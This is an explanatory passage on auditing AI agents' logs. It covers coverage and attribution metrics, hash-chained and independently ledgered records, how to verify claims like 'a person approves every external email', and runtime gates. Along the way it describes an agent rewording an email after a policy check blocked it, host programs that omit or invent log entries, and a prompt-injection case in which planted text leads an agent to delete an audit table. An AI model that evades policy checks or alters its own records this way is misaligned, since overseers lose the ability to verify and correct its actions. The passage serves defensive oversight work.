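In one of Nian and colleagues' examples, a log shows that an agent queried customer records and then sent an email. It omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent changed the content, and a person approved the second attempt. Without a record of those steps, an auditor can't tell whether the email was routine or a way around the block.

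Lifecycle phase coverage measures this kind of loss as the fraction of a run's phases that the log reveals. A phase is an unbroken series of steps of the same kind, and the log reveals it if an auditor can infer both that it happened and what kind it was. If the email run had six phases and the log reveals only the first and last, coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. Gap burden is the number of steps in the missing phases, so if those four phases contain seven steps, the gap burden is 7. This number is useful because a run with phase coverage of 0.9 might be missing one step or a thousand.

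The log alone is not enough to calculate either number. A missing approval phase may mean that nobody approved the action or that the approval went unrecorded. Nian and colleagues suggest that each phase may need explicit start and end markers, and they treat the problem as open.

The structural policy decidability rate applies to rules that a program can check against recorded fields, such as "this tool requires prior user approval". A check can find that the agent followed the rule, that it broke the rule, or that the log lacks the information to decide. Suppose the document agent has five rules: it may read files only in its assigned folder, delete nothing, send no email at night, email only the client, and send only what a lawyer has approved. If the log has an entry for every action but records only the tool, file path, time and result, an auditor can decide the first three rules, and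 the rate is 0.60. If the log also records the recipient, the auditor can decide the fourth rule, and the rate rises to 0.80.

This rate can be too high when the log is missing actions. A program that reads 180 compliant entries may report that the agent followed a rule even though one of the 20 unrecorded actions broke it. An organization could also raise the rate by adding rules that are easy to check.

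Attribution completeness measures whether a log preserves the whole chain of responsibility for each action, from whatever carried it out back to the person who started it. If the document agent's sub-agent opens an exhibit, the chain runs from the file tool to the sub-agent, the document agent and the lawyer. If the log stops at the sub-agent, the action doesn't count towards attribution completeness, but a companion metric, the average recovered length of the chain, counts two of the four links. When several agents jointly cause an outcome, there may be no single chain, so Nian and colleagues propose recovering the relevant part of the network of interactions instead.

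### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

To check the rule that the document agent may email only the client, an auditor needs to know who received each email. If the log format has fields for the time, agent, tool and result but not the recipient, a permitted email to the client and a forbidden one to a journalist produce the same kind of entry, and the auditor can't tell them apart however many entries the log contains.

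Nian and colleagues state the general result as Proposition 1. Let π be a rule that requires the set of fields F_π, and let E be the nonempty set of steps whose records could help decide it. If some field in F_π is missing from the records of every step in E, then π is undecidable. This follows because an auditor can decide π only if every field in F_π appears somewhere in those records.

They concede that this is "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from the meaning of "required". It matters in practice because several rules can depend on the same field. A log without recipients can't be used to check a rule against emailing opposing counsel, a rule against emailing personal accounts, or a limit on how many people receive a document. Omitting recipients barely affects the other scores. With five required fields per action, a log that omits only the recipient from its emails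 still has perfect coverage and a fidelity of at least 0.80.

A log that avoids the proposition's condition for failure may still not allow a verdict. If 49 of 50 email entries include a recipient, the field is no longer missing from every entry, but the firm still can't show that the remaining email complied. It might be able to show a violation, since one recorded email to a stranger is enough. The proposition also applies only to fields needed for any verdict. If outside emails require approval and the log shows that a lawyer approved every email, the firm has kept the rule no matter who received them.

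Another system's records may supply a field missing from the agent's log. For example, a mail gateway may store an email's recipients. But if no surviving record or other evidence reveals the field, later analysis cannot recover it, so the firm has to choose which fields to log before the agent acts.

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) points out such a gap in a draft standard for agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action requested but not arguments such as the recipient, which OWASP asks organizations to log. A log could meet the draft's minimum and still not show whether an agent followed the email rule.

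An auditor who cannot tell from the available logs whether an agent followed a rule should not report a violation. Zhao constructs a case in which an email required prior approval from a person. The agent's log contains no record of approval, and the firm has lost the approval server's log for that hour in a storage migration. Someone may have approved the email, so Zhao says reporting a violation would be an error. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

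### What agent logs commonly omit

A long log may still lack the necessary fields. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) links this problem to the purpose of the records, which is mostly to help developers reproduce failures and evaluators score tasks. A history of tool calls may show that an agent sent a message but not which request authorized the recipient, whether the message included private data, or who can retract it.

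Logs often omit the arguments of a tool call. OpenTelemetry is a widely used set of conventions for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes the chat history given to the model, which includes the arguments of earlier tool calls, an optional field that developers have to turn on. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also makes the text of a search and the documents it returns optional. With the default settings, a search entry could identify the database the document agent used, but not what it looked for or which clients' documents it received.

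Logs also tend to omit retries. If a log keeps only the final successful call, an agent that opened the right file at once looks the same as one that tried nine other clients' folders first. The nine failures might indicate a broken path or an attack, both worth investigating. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for giving agents access to tools, includes an identifier that links retries and the steps of a longer sequence, but makes it optional.

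Blocked attempts are worth logging even though they change nothing outside the agent. They show when a planted instruction has produced a tool call, and they are needed to calculate how often the controls deny legitimate work. *OpenPort Protocol* gives each event an outcome of success, denied or failed, and a code for the reason, such as a missing scope. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another proposed format, stores the call the model proposed separately from the command that ran, so an investigator can compare the two to see whether a gate or a faulty tool changed the call.

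If a log omits approvals, an auditor can't tell whether a person authorized an action or the agent took it alone. An entry that reads only "approved" is not much better. It should identify the person, so that an auditor can check that nobody approved their own request, and the content they approved, because the agent might change an email after a lawyer has read it. *OpenPort Protocol* stores the approver separately from the identity that performs the action. Wang and colleagues similarly separate identity from permission information, such as the scope in force at the time.

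When one agent delegates a task to another, a log can fail to show who was responsible for the resulting actions. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows an agent calling an outside service and receiving sensitive data. The log omits that another agent had delegated the task and that the first agent had chosen the third-party skill it used at runtime. IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a proposal for shared audit formats, lists questions that are hard to answer across systems from existing logs, including who initiated an action and how permissions changed during it. *Agent Flight Recorder* would have each delegated action carry the requesting agent's identity, a reference to the entry in that agent's log, and the scope of the authority that agent passed on.

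Actions inside tools are perhaps the hardest to capture. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tools may run outside the part of the system that is monitored. If an agent runs a script that deletes 300 files, its log may record the command in full but none of the deletions. Wang and colleagues distinguish logging built into an agent's software from interception at a boundary, such as a gateway or operating system. Built-in logging has direct access to details such as the agent's plan and the user's request, while interception at the file system could record all 300 deletions.

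Someone still has to match the two records, which can be difficult. For example, *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of coding agents' activity on GitHub, contains prompts, reasoning and tool calls, but does not include commits (saved changes to code) or link events in a project's timeline to the agent sessions that caused them. Some of this information appears in the text of the logs, but it may be hard to extract reliably.

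### Choosing which actions count

The action coverage rate depends heavily on its denominator, the set of policy-relevant actions. Nian and colleagues let each organization decide what belongs in this set, but define it independently of any particular list of rules. An organization therefore can't raise its rate by dropping a rule about emails and then excluding emails from the count. It also means the log will contain actions that nobody has written a rule for yet, which is useful after an unexpected incident.

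The organization also has to choose what counts as one action. If the script that deletes 300 files is one action, a log with an entry for the command has full coverage. If each deletion is an action, the same log might have coverage of 1/300. The second count is clearly better for a rule against deleting client files, but the first is enough for a rule about which scripts the agent may run. The organization should therefore define actions narrowly enough that no single action can include both permitted and forbidden effects.

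Systems make these choices differently. A draft for an "Agent Audit Trail" format, submitted to the IETF, says that inconsistent categories of action prevent meaningful comparison between systems. A shared format would solve only part of this problem because, as Wang and colleagues note, logs with the same structure can still differ in meaning. For example, two systems might both have an "approved" field, but one fills it in when a person clicks a button and the other when an automatic check passes.

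The true number of actions is also hard to find. The agent in the example took 200 actions, but a firm that has only the log would count 180 and report perfect coverage. The firm needs a second source, such as the mail gateway's record, or a test in which it knows exactly what the agent did.

The required fields also need to be chosen carefully, because record fidelity covers only the fields needed to reconstruct an action's effect, and a rule may depend on something else. A log could describe every email with a fidelity of 1.0 and still have no field for the lawyer's approval. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends that evaluators match what they log to the problem they want to diagnose. That advice is about benchmark tests, but it also suits deployed agents. An organization can list the questions it expects to face after an incident and check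 that its log format captures the information needed to answer each one.

### Why there is no standard for "enough"

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if its scores on the six metrics and its integrity grade all meet thresholds the organization has set. For gap burden, meeting the threshold means scoring at or below it.

They do not say what the thresholds should be, but they suggest consulting experts, working from legal requirements or running benchmarks to set them. They also have not measured all the dimensions together on a deployed system, so there are no results for judging whether 0.90 is typical or poor. The right thresholds probably depend on each deployment's risks, regulations and rules, and nobody has yet established a method for setting them.

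It would make more sense to set a coverage threshold for each class of action than to set one for all actions. Little may be lost if a log omits 10% of an agent's reads of public web pages, but if it omits 10% of the agent's payments, the firm can't say where that money went. The threshold would be 100% for irreversible actions and lower where a mistake would be easy to correct. Checking compliance with a rule that permits no exceptions also requires a complete record of the actions it covers, because even one unrecorded action, such as an email, could have broken it.

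### Privacy, volume and cost

The fields that make a log useful are often the most sensitive. The document agent's arguments and results include client names, legal advice and whole documents, so a full log would be a second copy of the firm's confidential files that whoever maintains the logging system could read. An earlier version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI events* listed privacy and data size among its reasons for capturing inputs and outputs only when an application enables capture. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that rich logs can also be used to monitor workers.

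Data minimization, the privacy-law principle that an organization should keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, conflicts with keeping full records. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and mention redaction, restricted access and cryptographic methods, but do not establish which preserve enough evidence for an audit. Surapani and colleagues add encryption of selected fields and limits on how long logs are kept, and say that logs shared between organizations need more work.

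Zhao advises keeping only the fields that the rule requires. In Zhao's hypothetical example, the mail gateway stores a hash of each attachment, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. An auditor can confirm that the agent sent the approved file by comparing this hash with the one on the approval, so the log doesn't need a copy of the file. The recipient's address has to stay readable, or at least be stored in a form that can be compared with the approved address.

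This works well for questions the firm anticipated. If a client later asks whether an attachment contained their bank details, the firm can't tell from the hash unless it has kept the file somewhere else. A reasonable compromise is to keep the short fields for every action and the full content for a limited time under tighter access, but the firm still has to set that limit by guessing how soon someone will notice a problem.

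The volume of activity also limits how much a log can cover. *AgentLogs* contains 28,487,431 tool calls from May 2025 through September 2026, almost all from one company's cloud coding agent working in public repositories. Surapani and colleagues say that recording and searching the links between information and the actions it influenced takes the most resources of any part of a log at scale.

Generated reasoning is an obvious candidate for removal. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend monitoring it, though they also advise storage-efficient logging. *Agent Flight Recorder* deliberately excludes it and keeps the proposed action. Excluding it makes little difference when checking rules about actions, because an email to the wrong person breaks the rule whatever reasoning came before it. Reasoning is more useful for working out why the agent sent the email, so a firm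 might keep it briefly and delete it once nobody is investigating the run.

Sampling, which keeps records of only some operations, is a riskier way to save space. OpenTelemetry's conventions allow it, and it works well for estimating average response times. But if the firm keeps records of a random tenth of its agent's actions, its action coverage rate falls to about 0.10, and a single forbidden email has a 90% chance of not being logged.

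## Whether a log is complete and can be trusted

A firm can prove that nobody has altered its agent's log and still not know whether the log has an entry for every email the agent sent. A log has integrity if its entries are unaltered, and it is complete if every event has an entry. The usual technical protections for logs cover only integrity. Financial auditors also check occurrence, meaning that each recorded event happened. Zhao applies an international auditing standard's distinction between occurrence and completeness to agents' logs.

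### How a log is sealed

Nian and colleagues grade log integrity on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. With no protection, anyone who can edit the file can change an entry without leaving a trace. Append-only storage allows new entries but prevents old ones from being deleted or reordered. An auditor has to trust the storage system to enforce this, because the entries contain nothing that would reveal a change.

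A hash chain adds a check to the entries. The logging software computes a hash of each new entry together with the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the new entry and H is the hash function. Suppose entry 57 in the document agent's log records an email to a journalist, and someone changes the recipient to the client. The altered entry no longer matches h₅₇. Recomputing h₅₇ fixes that mismatch but creates one at entry 58, whose hash depends on h₅₇, and so on to the end of the log.

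Someone who controls the whole file can recompute every hash from entry 57 onwards, and the new chain will pass. To detect this, an outside party needs to hold a checkpoint, a copy of the latest hash at a known time, because the rewritten chain will not match it.

Logging software can digitally sign entries with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the text is what the key's holder signed. An outsider can't forge an entry without the private key, but the firm has that key, so it can rewrite the log and sign the new version.

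A hash chain also can't reveal the deletion of its last entry, because no later entry depends on it. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) deleted one random entry from a chained log in each of 2,000 trials. The chain alone revealed 88.2% of the deletions, and every deletion it missed was of the last entry. Adding a checkpoint of the latest hash raised detection to 100%. The 88.2% figure is a poor guide to real attacks, because a person hiding a recent action would choose to delete the last entry.

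### A sealed log with missing entries

If the logging software never writes an entry for an email, there is nothing to hash or sign, so the hash chain runs unbroken from the entry before the email to the entry after it.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log kept by the host program of aider, a coding agent, and made the program write false records. In 14 runs, the program left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never generated. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after the program wrote them.

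Logs can also lose content by accident. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call per turn. If the model proposes more than one, the host program refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but its log omits both the reply and the refusal. SWE-agent's logs were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The refused calls never ran, so the omissions hid only what the model attempted.

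Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum, but in each case the framework itself wrote the log. These judgements came from a language model, and a second model from another company gave the same result for 15 of the 16. People did not check this particular finding.

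Without an outside record, a careful reader can't reliably tell whether a log is complete and accurate. Dai and colleagues removed, rewrote or invented one item in each of 115 logs. They then showed the original and altered logs separately to three models and a panel of people.

| Reader | Altered logs judged altered | Original logs judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
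| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations but also rejected two in five genuine logs. Dai and colleagues had screened the alterations to make them hard to spot, so cruder changes might be easier to notice. The same models correctly named the software fault the agent was working on in 74% to 91% of runs. So a log can be useful for diagnosis even when its reader can't tell whether it is accurate.

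### A record that the agent does not write

An auditor can compare the agent's log with an independent record. Dai and colleagues kept one at two points that the host program could not bypass. A proxy recorded all traffic to and from the model, and the test environment recorded every process started and every file changed. The host program could not write to this record.

An item in the ledger but not in the log is an omission, and an item in the log with no counterpart in the ledger is an invention or a rewritten entry. Comparing the log with the ledger exposed every false record in the 28 falsified aider runs.

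In a stricter test, Dai and colleagues fixed all the comparison rules before 84 new runs with a different company's model. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It also flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered logs, but these were not false alarms, because SWE-agent had dropped calls from them. An earlier test found 109 of 115 alterations but flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs with the exemptions chosen in advance. Adding exemptions afterwards reduced that to one, so the later test is better evidence of how the method would work on new logs.

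Records made at the proxy and in the environment reveal different problems. In one experiment, a program changed a failed software test result to a pass before it reached the model or the proxy's log, so the proxy recorded the false result. The environment's record included the process's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs in which a test had failed.

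An operator that also controls the independent ledger could still rewrite it. Dai and colleagues checked their ledger against the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and all matched exactly. They tested only coding tasks of at most seven minutes under one operator.

### Three conditions for supporting a claim

Organizations make broad claims about their agents, such as "every action is logged" or "a person approves every external email". Zhao argues that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

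For a claim that every action complied with a policy, the verdict can be:

- **Contradicted**, if the records establish that at least one action broke the policy.
- **Supported**, if there is evidence that the records cover every relevant action and each one complied.
- **Undecidable**, in all other cases. The auditor should then name the missing record.

Zhao's proofs assume that the agent and the team that runs it write their own records, and that they may omit actions but never invent them. The proofs also assume that independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record what passes through them, and that the agent's team can't change those records. Finally, they assume that if an independent system records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's owner gave it.

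Two versions of March could leave identical records, one in which every email had approval and one in which the agent also sent an unapproved email and left it out of its log. An auditor who has only those records must reach the same verdict in both cases. Either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of them, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Zhao derives each of the three conditions by constructing such a pair.

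**Coverage** requires evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation. If the agent could have sent a forbidden email during the month without changing any independent record, the auditor can't support the claim that it sent none. A log written only by the agent is never enough, because the agent could have left the email out.

Proving **authorization** requires independent evidence that a person approved the details that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient and attachment. If only the agent recorded the approval, the independent records would be the same even if nobody had given it. An independent record of approval that omits the recipient leaves a similar gap, since the person may have approved sending the email to someone else.

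Checking a log for missing events requires a separate test from checking its integrity. If an agent sends an email and the log omits it, the signatures, hash chain and outside checkpoint of the other entries still verify. They would also verify if the agent had never sent the email, so they can't show whether it did.

The proofs' value depends on how well their assumptions fit a real system. Dai and colleagues showed that a host program can invent entries, which Zhao's model excludes. Allowing invented entries would only add possible histories, so supporting a claim would still require meeting the conditions. But it would weaken a contradiction that relied on the agent's own log. A stolen or shared account would also undermine an apparently independent approval.

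Meeting the conditions does not guarantee a verdict of "supported". A gateway's log covers every email only if the agent has no other way to send one. Much less evidence is needed to contradict a claim that every email was approved, because one email known to come from the agent is enough if the approval log is complete and shows no approval for it.

### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao applies the method to a case in which a firm's document agent emails files to outside recipients. Zhao created the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the case illustrates the reasoning but doesn't measure how well auditors would perform.

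The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao rewrites this as the claim that, in March 2026, every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, an authorization server must first issue a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. One grant can cover several documents for the same recipient. Zhao's claim is narrower because it leaves out emails without attachments and covers only one month.

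The relevant records are the agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which permits the agent to email any address and includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could do, but not what it sent in March or whether the approval step worked, so the auditor can't determine whether the claim about March is true.

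In State B, all three logs agree about one email. The server recorded a person's approval of the recipient and attachment at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later with the same recipient and hash. This email complied with P-7. To support the March claim, the auditor would have to match every other delivery in the same way.

In State C, the agent sent an attachment to a press address after someone clicked to confirm it in the chat interface. The gateway recorded the delivery, but the server's log contains no matching grant. If the server's log is complete for the period in which someone could have issued the grant, the email broke P-7 and contradicts the March claim, regardless of how many other emails complied.

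State D is the case, described earlier, of an email whose approval log was lost, and it is undecidable.

In State E, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and every check passes. It lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth through a route it does not log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant for the fourth email, but P-7 covers only emails the agent sent, so the verdict is undecidable until another record identifies the sender. The gateway could prevent this ambiguity by recording which program sent each email.

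None of the five states supports the March claim. It would be supported if the gateway's log covered every external email that month and the auditor could match each of the agent's deliveries to a valid grant issued beforehand.

### Why a click is not a grant

The click in State C is not enough evidence of approval, even though the agent's log records the recipient and attachment beside it. The agent's own interface wrote the record of the click, so it shows only that the interface logged a confirmation under a user's account. No independent record shows whether the person clicked, what the screen displayed, or whether the agent sent the same email afterwards.

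A grant comes from a server outside the agent's control and is tied to specific details. In Zhao's case, the server signs the grant, and an auditor can compare the recipient and attachment hash in it with what the gateway delivered. The draft internet standard behind the example also requires a local confirmation to be bound to a grant.

The person in State C may have fully intended to send the email. The verdict means only that the firm did not follow its policy. Even a valid grant doesn't show that the person read the attachment or understood the consequences. Constant requests encourage people to approve without thinking, so Zhao favours letting one approval cover a limited batch, which an auditor can still check.

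### Records that are complete by construction

Comparing logs finds omissions after they happen. Tallam proposes preventing them by having the component that authorizes an action also create its audit record. When the document agent proposes an email, this component checks the agent's authority and starts a record of the decision. The systems that control the network, identities, data and the agent's computer then carry out the decision and add their results to the record. The software then signs the record and adds it to a hash chain.

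Tallam calls such records "complete by construction" because completeness no longer depends on each developer remembering to write a log entry. The argument assumes that every action requires a decision (complete mediation) and that every decision creates a record.

A log of authorization decisions is incomplete if an action can bypass the authorization component. For example, if a tool keeps an old mail credential and sends a message directly, the component makes no decision, so there is no record, and the signed chain of all the other decisions still passes verification. File deletions inside an authorized script could go unrecorded in the same way.

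Tallam acknowledges that the design depends on what the agent's software exposes. The design requires checks at seven points, from when the agent forms a plan to when the audit record is written. Nearly all agent software allows a check just before a tool call, but little of it exposes the plan, and support for the points in between is inconsistent. The design also assumes that attackers have not compromised the authorization component.

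Each record would carry identifiers for related records, such as the request that started a task or a sub-agent's later action. If one of those records disappears, an auditor can see that it is missing instead of concluding that nothing happened. The identifiers don't reveal actions that bypassed the system and were never recorded.

Tallam tested the core software on 1,000 simulated workflows. In every case, the set of actions reconstructed from some of the records included everything the workflow had done. The design also requires this set to narrow as more records become available, but in the reported test it never shrank. The tests used simulated agents and control systems, so they don't show that records would be complete in a real deployment. An independent delivery log would still be needed to find emails that took another route.

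### What can be recovered without a log

Sometimes the only surviving evidence is a text that several agents wrote together. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, which marks each agent's writing so that an auditor can later identify which agent wrote each part.

A language model generates text in small units called tokens, and gives every possible next token a score. Implicit execution tracing slightly changes these scores in a pattern determined by the agent's secret key and the preceding text. The pattern is too faint to detect in a single word but becomes detectable over a passage.

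The auditor has a registry of all the agents' keys. For each token j and agent a, the method calculates xⱼ(a), a measure of how well the token fits that agent's pattern, and averages it over a window of w tokens:

f(t, a) = (1/w) Σ xⱼ(a), for j from t to t + w − 1

The experiments used a window of 64 tokens. A change in the gap between the leading agent's score and the others' suggests a boundary between text written by different agents. The method splits the text at these boundaries and assigns each segment to the agent whose pattern fits it best.

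In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the correct agent. The average overlap between each agent's true and recovered text, measured as their intersection divided by their union, was 0.814 to 0.843. Without any marks to use, two general-purpose models assigned fewer than a third of tokens correctly. Existing watermarking methods, adapted to give each agent its own key, assigned 74.4% to 84.2% correctly, so marking the text at all accounts for much of the benefit.

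Knowing which agent wrote each part helped less with identifying which agent caused a failure. Nian, Cao and colleagues removed the agents' names from transcripts in a benchmark of failed multi-agent tasks. Three diagnostic methods then identified the responsible agent in at most 4.17% of cases without the marks, and in 21.5% to 24.5% with them. On marked transcripts that kept the names, the same methods scored 33.1% to 54.2%.

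The method also assumes that every agent honestly applies its own mark before anything goes wrong, and it does not address an attacker who removes or forges one. Rewriting the text weakens the marks too. Translating it into Chinese and back reduced token accuracy by more than five percentage points, even though the auditor knew the true boundaries between authors.

The method recovers the order of the agents' segments in the final text, which may differ from the order in which the agents worked or exchanged messages. It can't recover actions that left no text. If the law firm lost all its logs, the marks might show which sub-agent wrote a damaging sentence in the summary, but not who received the email, which files the agent opened, whether a gate had blocked an earlier attempt, or whether a lawyer approved the final one.

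## Whether controls can be enforced without records

Agents' logs are often incomplete, so it matters whether an organization can control actions it doesn't record. The argument that it can't has four steps:

1. A control is a rule plus a means of making the rule hold.
2. That means has to register the actions the rule covers.
3. Nobody can block, review or correct an action that nothing has registered.
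4. Enforcement therefore reaches no further than the log's coverage.

The definition in the first step is reasonable. It excludes instructions in an agent's prompt, which nothing outside the model enforces.

The weak point in the four-step argument is the word "register", which can mean either inspecting an action or recording it. The argument treats the inspected actions and the recorded actions as the same set. A runtime gate has to inspect a call before it takes effect in order to block it, but it doesn't have to record the call. If the law firm's mail service refuses every address except the client's and keeps no log, the rule is still enforced. People can review and correct actions that are logged or that they learn about in other ways, such as when a stranger reports receiving a confidential email.

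The argument does apply to gates if "the log's coverage" is replaced with "what the gate inspects". The guarantee in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) depends on complete mediation, meaning that every policy-relevant action is checked. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a design for applying one set of policies to many kinds of agent, likewise excludes actions that bypass its checks.

### Rules that depend on earlier actions

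Some gates can't work without a memory of what the agent has done. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* identifies which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a system as it runs. In Basin and colleagues' (2012) summary, the sequence of actions so far must be enough to decide whether the system has complied, and a sequence can comply only if it also complied at every earlier point. Rules that depend on an agent's history can meet these conditions.

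For example, the firm might forbid its document agent from emailing anyone outside the firm after opening a file of privileged notes. The email looks ordinary on its own, so the gate needs a record of what the agent read earlier. If the agent opened the notes through a tool the gate doesn't monitor, the gate will allow the email. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) says that history-based checks enforce a rule across several calls only when the monitor observes those calls.

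Enforcing a control can require very little memory. One yes-or-no value is enough for the rule about privileged notes, and a counter is enough for a limit of ten emails a day, but neither would help an auditor reconstruct what happened.

A single-use approval needs a more durable record, because the limit can't be enforced unless the system records that the approval has been used. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) describes a gate that accepts a signed pass for one exact action and marks the pass as used before it releases the request. If two regional gates keep separate lists of used passes, each will accept a copy of the same pass, and the action can happen twice. Restoring a gate's database from an old backup could also make a used pass valid again.

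### A credential that nobody issued

The four-step argument leads to the strong claim that there is no enforcement without logs. A weaker claim is that nobody can demonstrate enforcement without logs.

The strong claim is false, and the best counterexample is withholding a credential. Noyan argues for task-scoped permissions because an agent cannot misuse a credential it doesn't have, however cleverly it reasons or evades monitoring. If the document agent has no credential for other clients' folders, the file service will refuse its requests for them even if it logs nothing. If the agent's computer also has no network connection to that service, there is no request to inspect.

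The counterexample applies only to permissions an agent can do without. The document agent's job includes sending email, so the firm has to control how the agent uses that permission.

Even where withholding a credential works, the firm needs records to show that the limit held. Suppose an auditor asks in April whether the agent could open other clients' folders in March. The firm can't tell from the current settings, because an administrator might have granted access on 10 March and removed it two days later. It could tell from a complete history of the credentials and permissions it issued, at least for the routes that the history covers. The weaker claim, that demonstrating enforcement takes records, is therefore right, but a record of what administrators did is sometimes enough without a log of the agent's actions.

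A control can also fail while appearing to work. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the approval, cancellation and timeout functions of six agent frameworks and found that none fully stopped an agent's actions as the functions' names imply. In five of them, one action could take effect while the agent was supposedly paused for a person to decide on another. Khan found this by having each test tool write a log entry when it acted.

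Records also help find other routes to the same resource. The document agent might reach a forbidden folder through a copy on a shared drive, an old key left in a settings file, or a second agent with wider access. The missing credential blocks none of these routes, but the file service's own log could show which identity opened the folder.

Finally, records help a firm set the right permissions. In Noyan's tests, task scoping left roughly a fifth of tasks without a permission they needed. The firm could find many of the missing permissions in a log of refused requests. Without one, it has to rely on complaints.

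### What a partial log can show about compliance

Suppose a rule covers 10,000 of an agent's actions in a year. The log has entries for 9,000 of them, and 9 of those entries are violations. The compliance rate among logged actions is 99.90%, but the 1,000 unlogged actions could include any number of violations from 0 to 1,000. If T is the total number of actions, m the number missing from the log and v the number of recorded violations, then:

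(T − v − m) / T ≤ compliance rate ≤ (T − v) / T

The lower bound is (10,000 − 9 − 1,000) / 10,000, or 89.91%. The upper bound is (10,000 − 9) / 10,000, or 99.91%. The true rate could be anywhere between them, and the log alone is no basis for preferring one value to another.

The distance between the bounds is m / T, which is one minus the action coverage rate. It therefore shrinks only if coverage improves, however many actions the agent takes. With 90% coverage and no recorded violations, the firm could claim only that at least 90% of actions complied. With 9 recorded violations in 10,000 actions, it could claim at least 99% compliance only if no more than 91 entries were missing.

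These bounds assume the firm knows the total, which requires an independent count such as the mail gateway's. Without one, the firm can't calculate a lower bound. They also assume each entry has enough detail to judge the action. If the rule concerns recipients and 500 of the 9,000 entries have no recipient, the firm can't tell whether those 500 emails complied, and the lower bound falls to 84.91%.

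Random sampling can narrow the range considerably. Suppose the mail gateway has a record of the 1,000 missing actions, and an auditor investigates 100 of them at random and finds no violations. The auditor can then be 95% confident that fewer than 30 of the 1,000 were violations, which puts the overall compliance rate at about 99.6% or higher. The other 900 could still include some violations.

If the log had lost entries at random, the firm would not need this extra work. The 9,000 logged actions would be a random sample, and the best estimate would be about one more violation among the missing 1,000.

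But entries are rarely missing at random. Logs often omit retries, approvals and handoffs between agents. Violations are probably more common in these events than in routine file reads, because something has already gone wrong or authority is being transferred. An action may also be missing because it bypassed the gate, in which case nothing checked it. And someone who deliberately breaks a rule has a reason to avoid or delete the log. If 5% of the missing actions were violations, that would be 50 violations, more than five times as many as among the year's logged actions.

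### One gate that blocks and records

An organization doesn't always need separate systems for enforcement and logging. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents an open-source gate that does both. A small piece of code in the agent's software intercepts each tool call the model proposes, pauses the agent, and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate service. The service extracts all the text from the arguments, including text in nested structures, compares it with 22 patterns associated with known attacks, and then applies the organization's own policies.

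The service allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person, who has up to five minutes to decide. The service writes the decision to a log, signs the entry and adds it to a hash chain. According to Nian and colleagues, each entry includes the tool's name, its full arguments and output, the time and the policy decision. The log identifies the agent that made the call but not the whole chain of delegation behind it.

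In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarize customer feedback. Text planted in the feedback leads the model to propose a database command that reads the users table and then deletes a table called "audit_log". Monitoring software that records calls only after they run could not have prevented the deletion, and the command would have destroyed any evidence in that table. Enforcement and logging therefore depend on each other, because a log that an agent can modify needs a control to protect it.

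Yuan and colleagues tested Aegis on 48 attacks they had assembled from known techniques, and it blocked all of them. It also wrongly blocked 6 of 500 legitimate calls (1.2%), all of them database queries with an ordinary "or" condition that resembled an attack. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. Users would be unlikely to notice, because a language model typically takes at least a second to respond.

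The delay is the most convincing of these results, although the service ran locally and a distant server would add network delay. The attack result is much weaker evidence. Yuan and colleagues chose the attacks and wrote the patterns that caught them, and they acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample of real ones, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. Nian and colleagues, who include two of Aegis's developers, cite the same tests to show that such gates are practical, but acknowledge that this evidence comes from their own tools. No independent group has reported a replication.

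The patterns also don't cover many of the rules an organization cares about. A polite email to a journalist with a client's document attached might match none of the patterns. To stop it, the organization would have to write a policy listing the permitted recipients.

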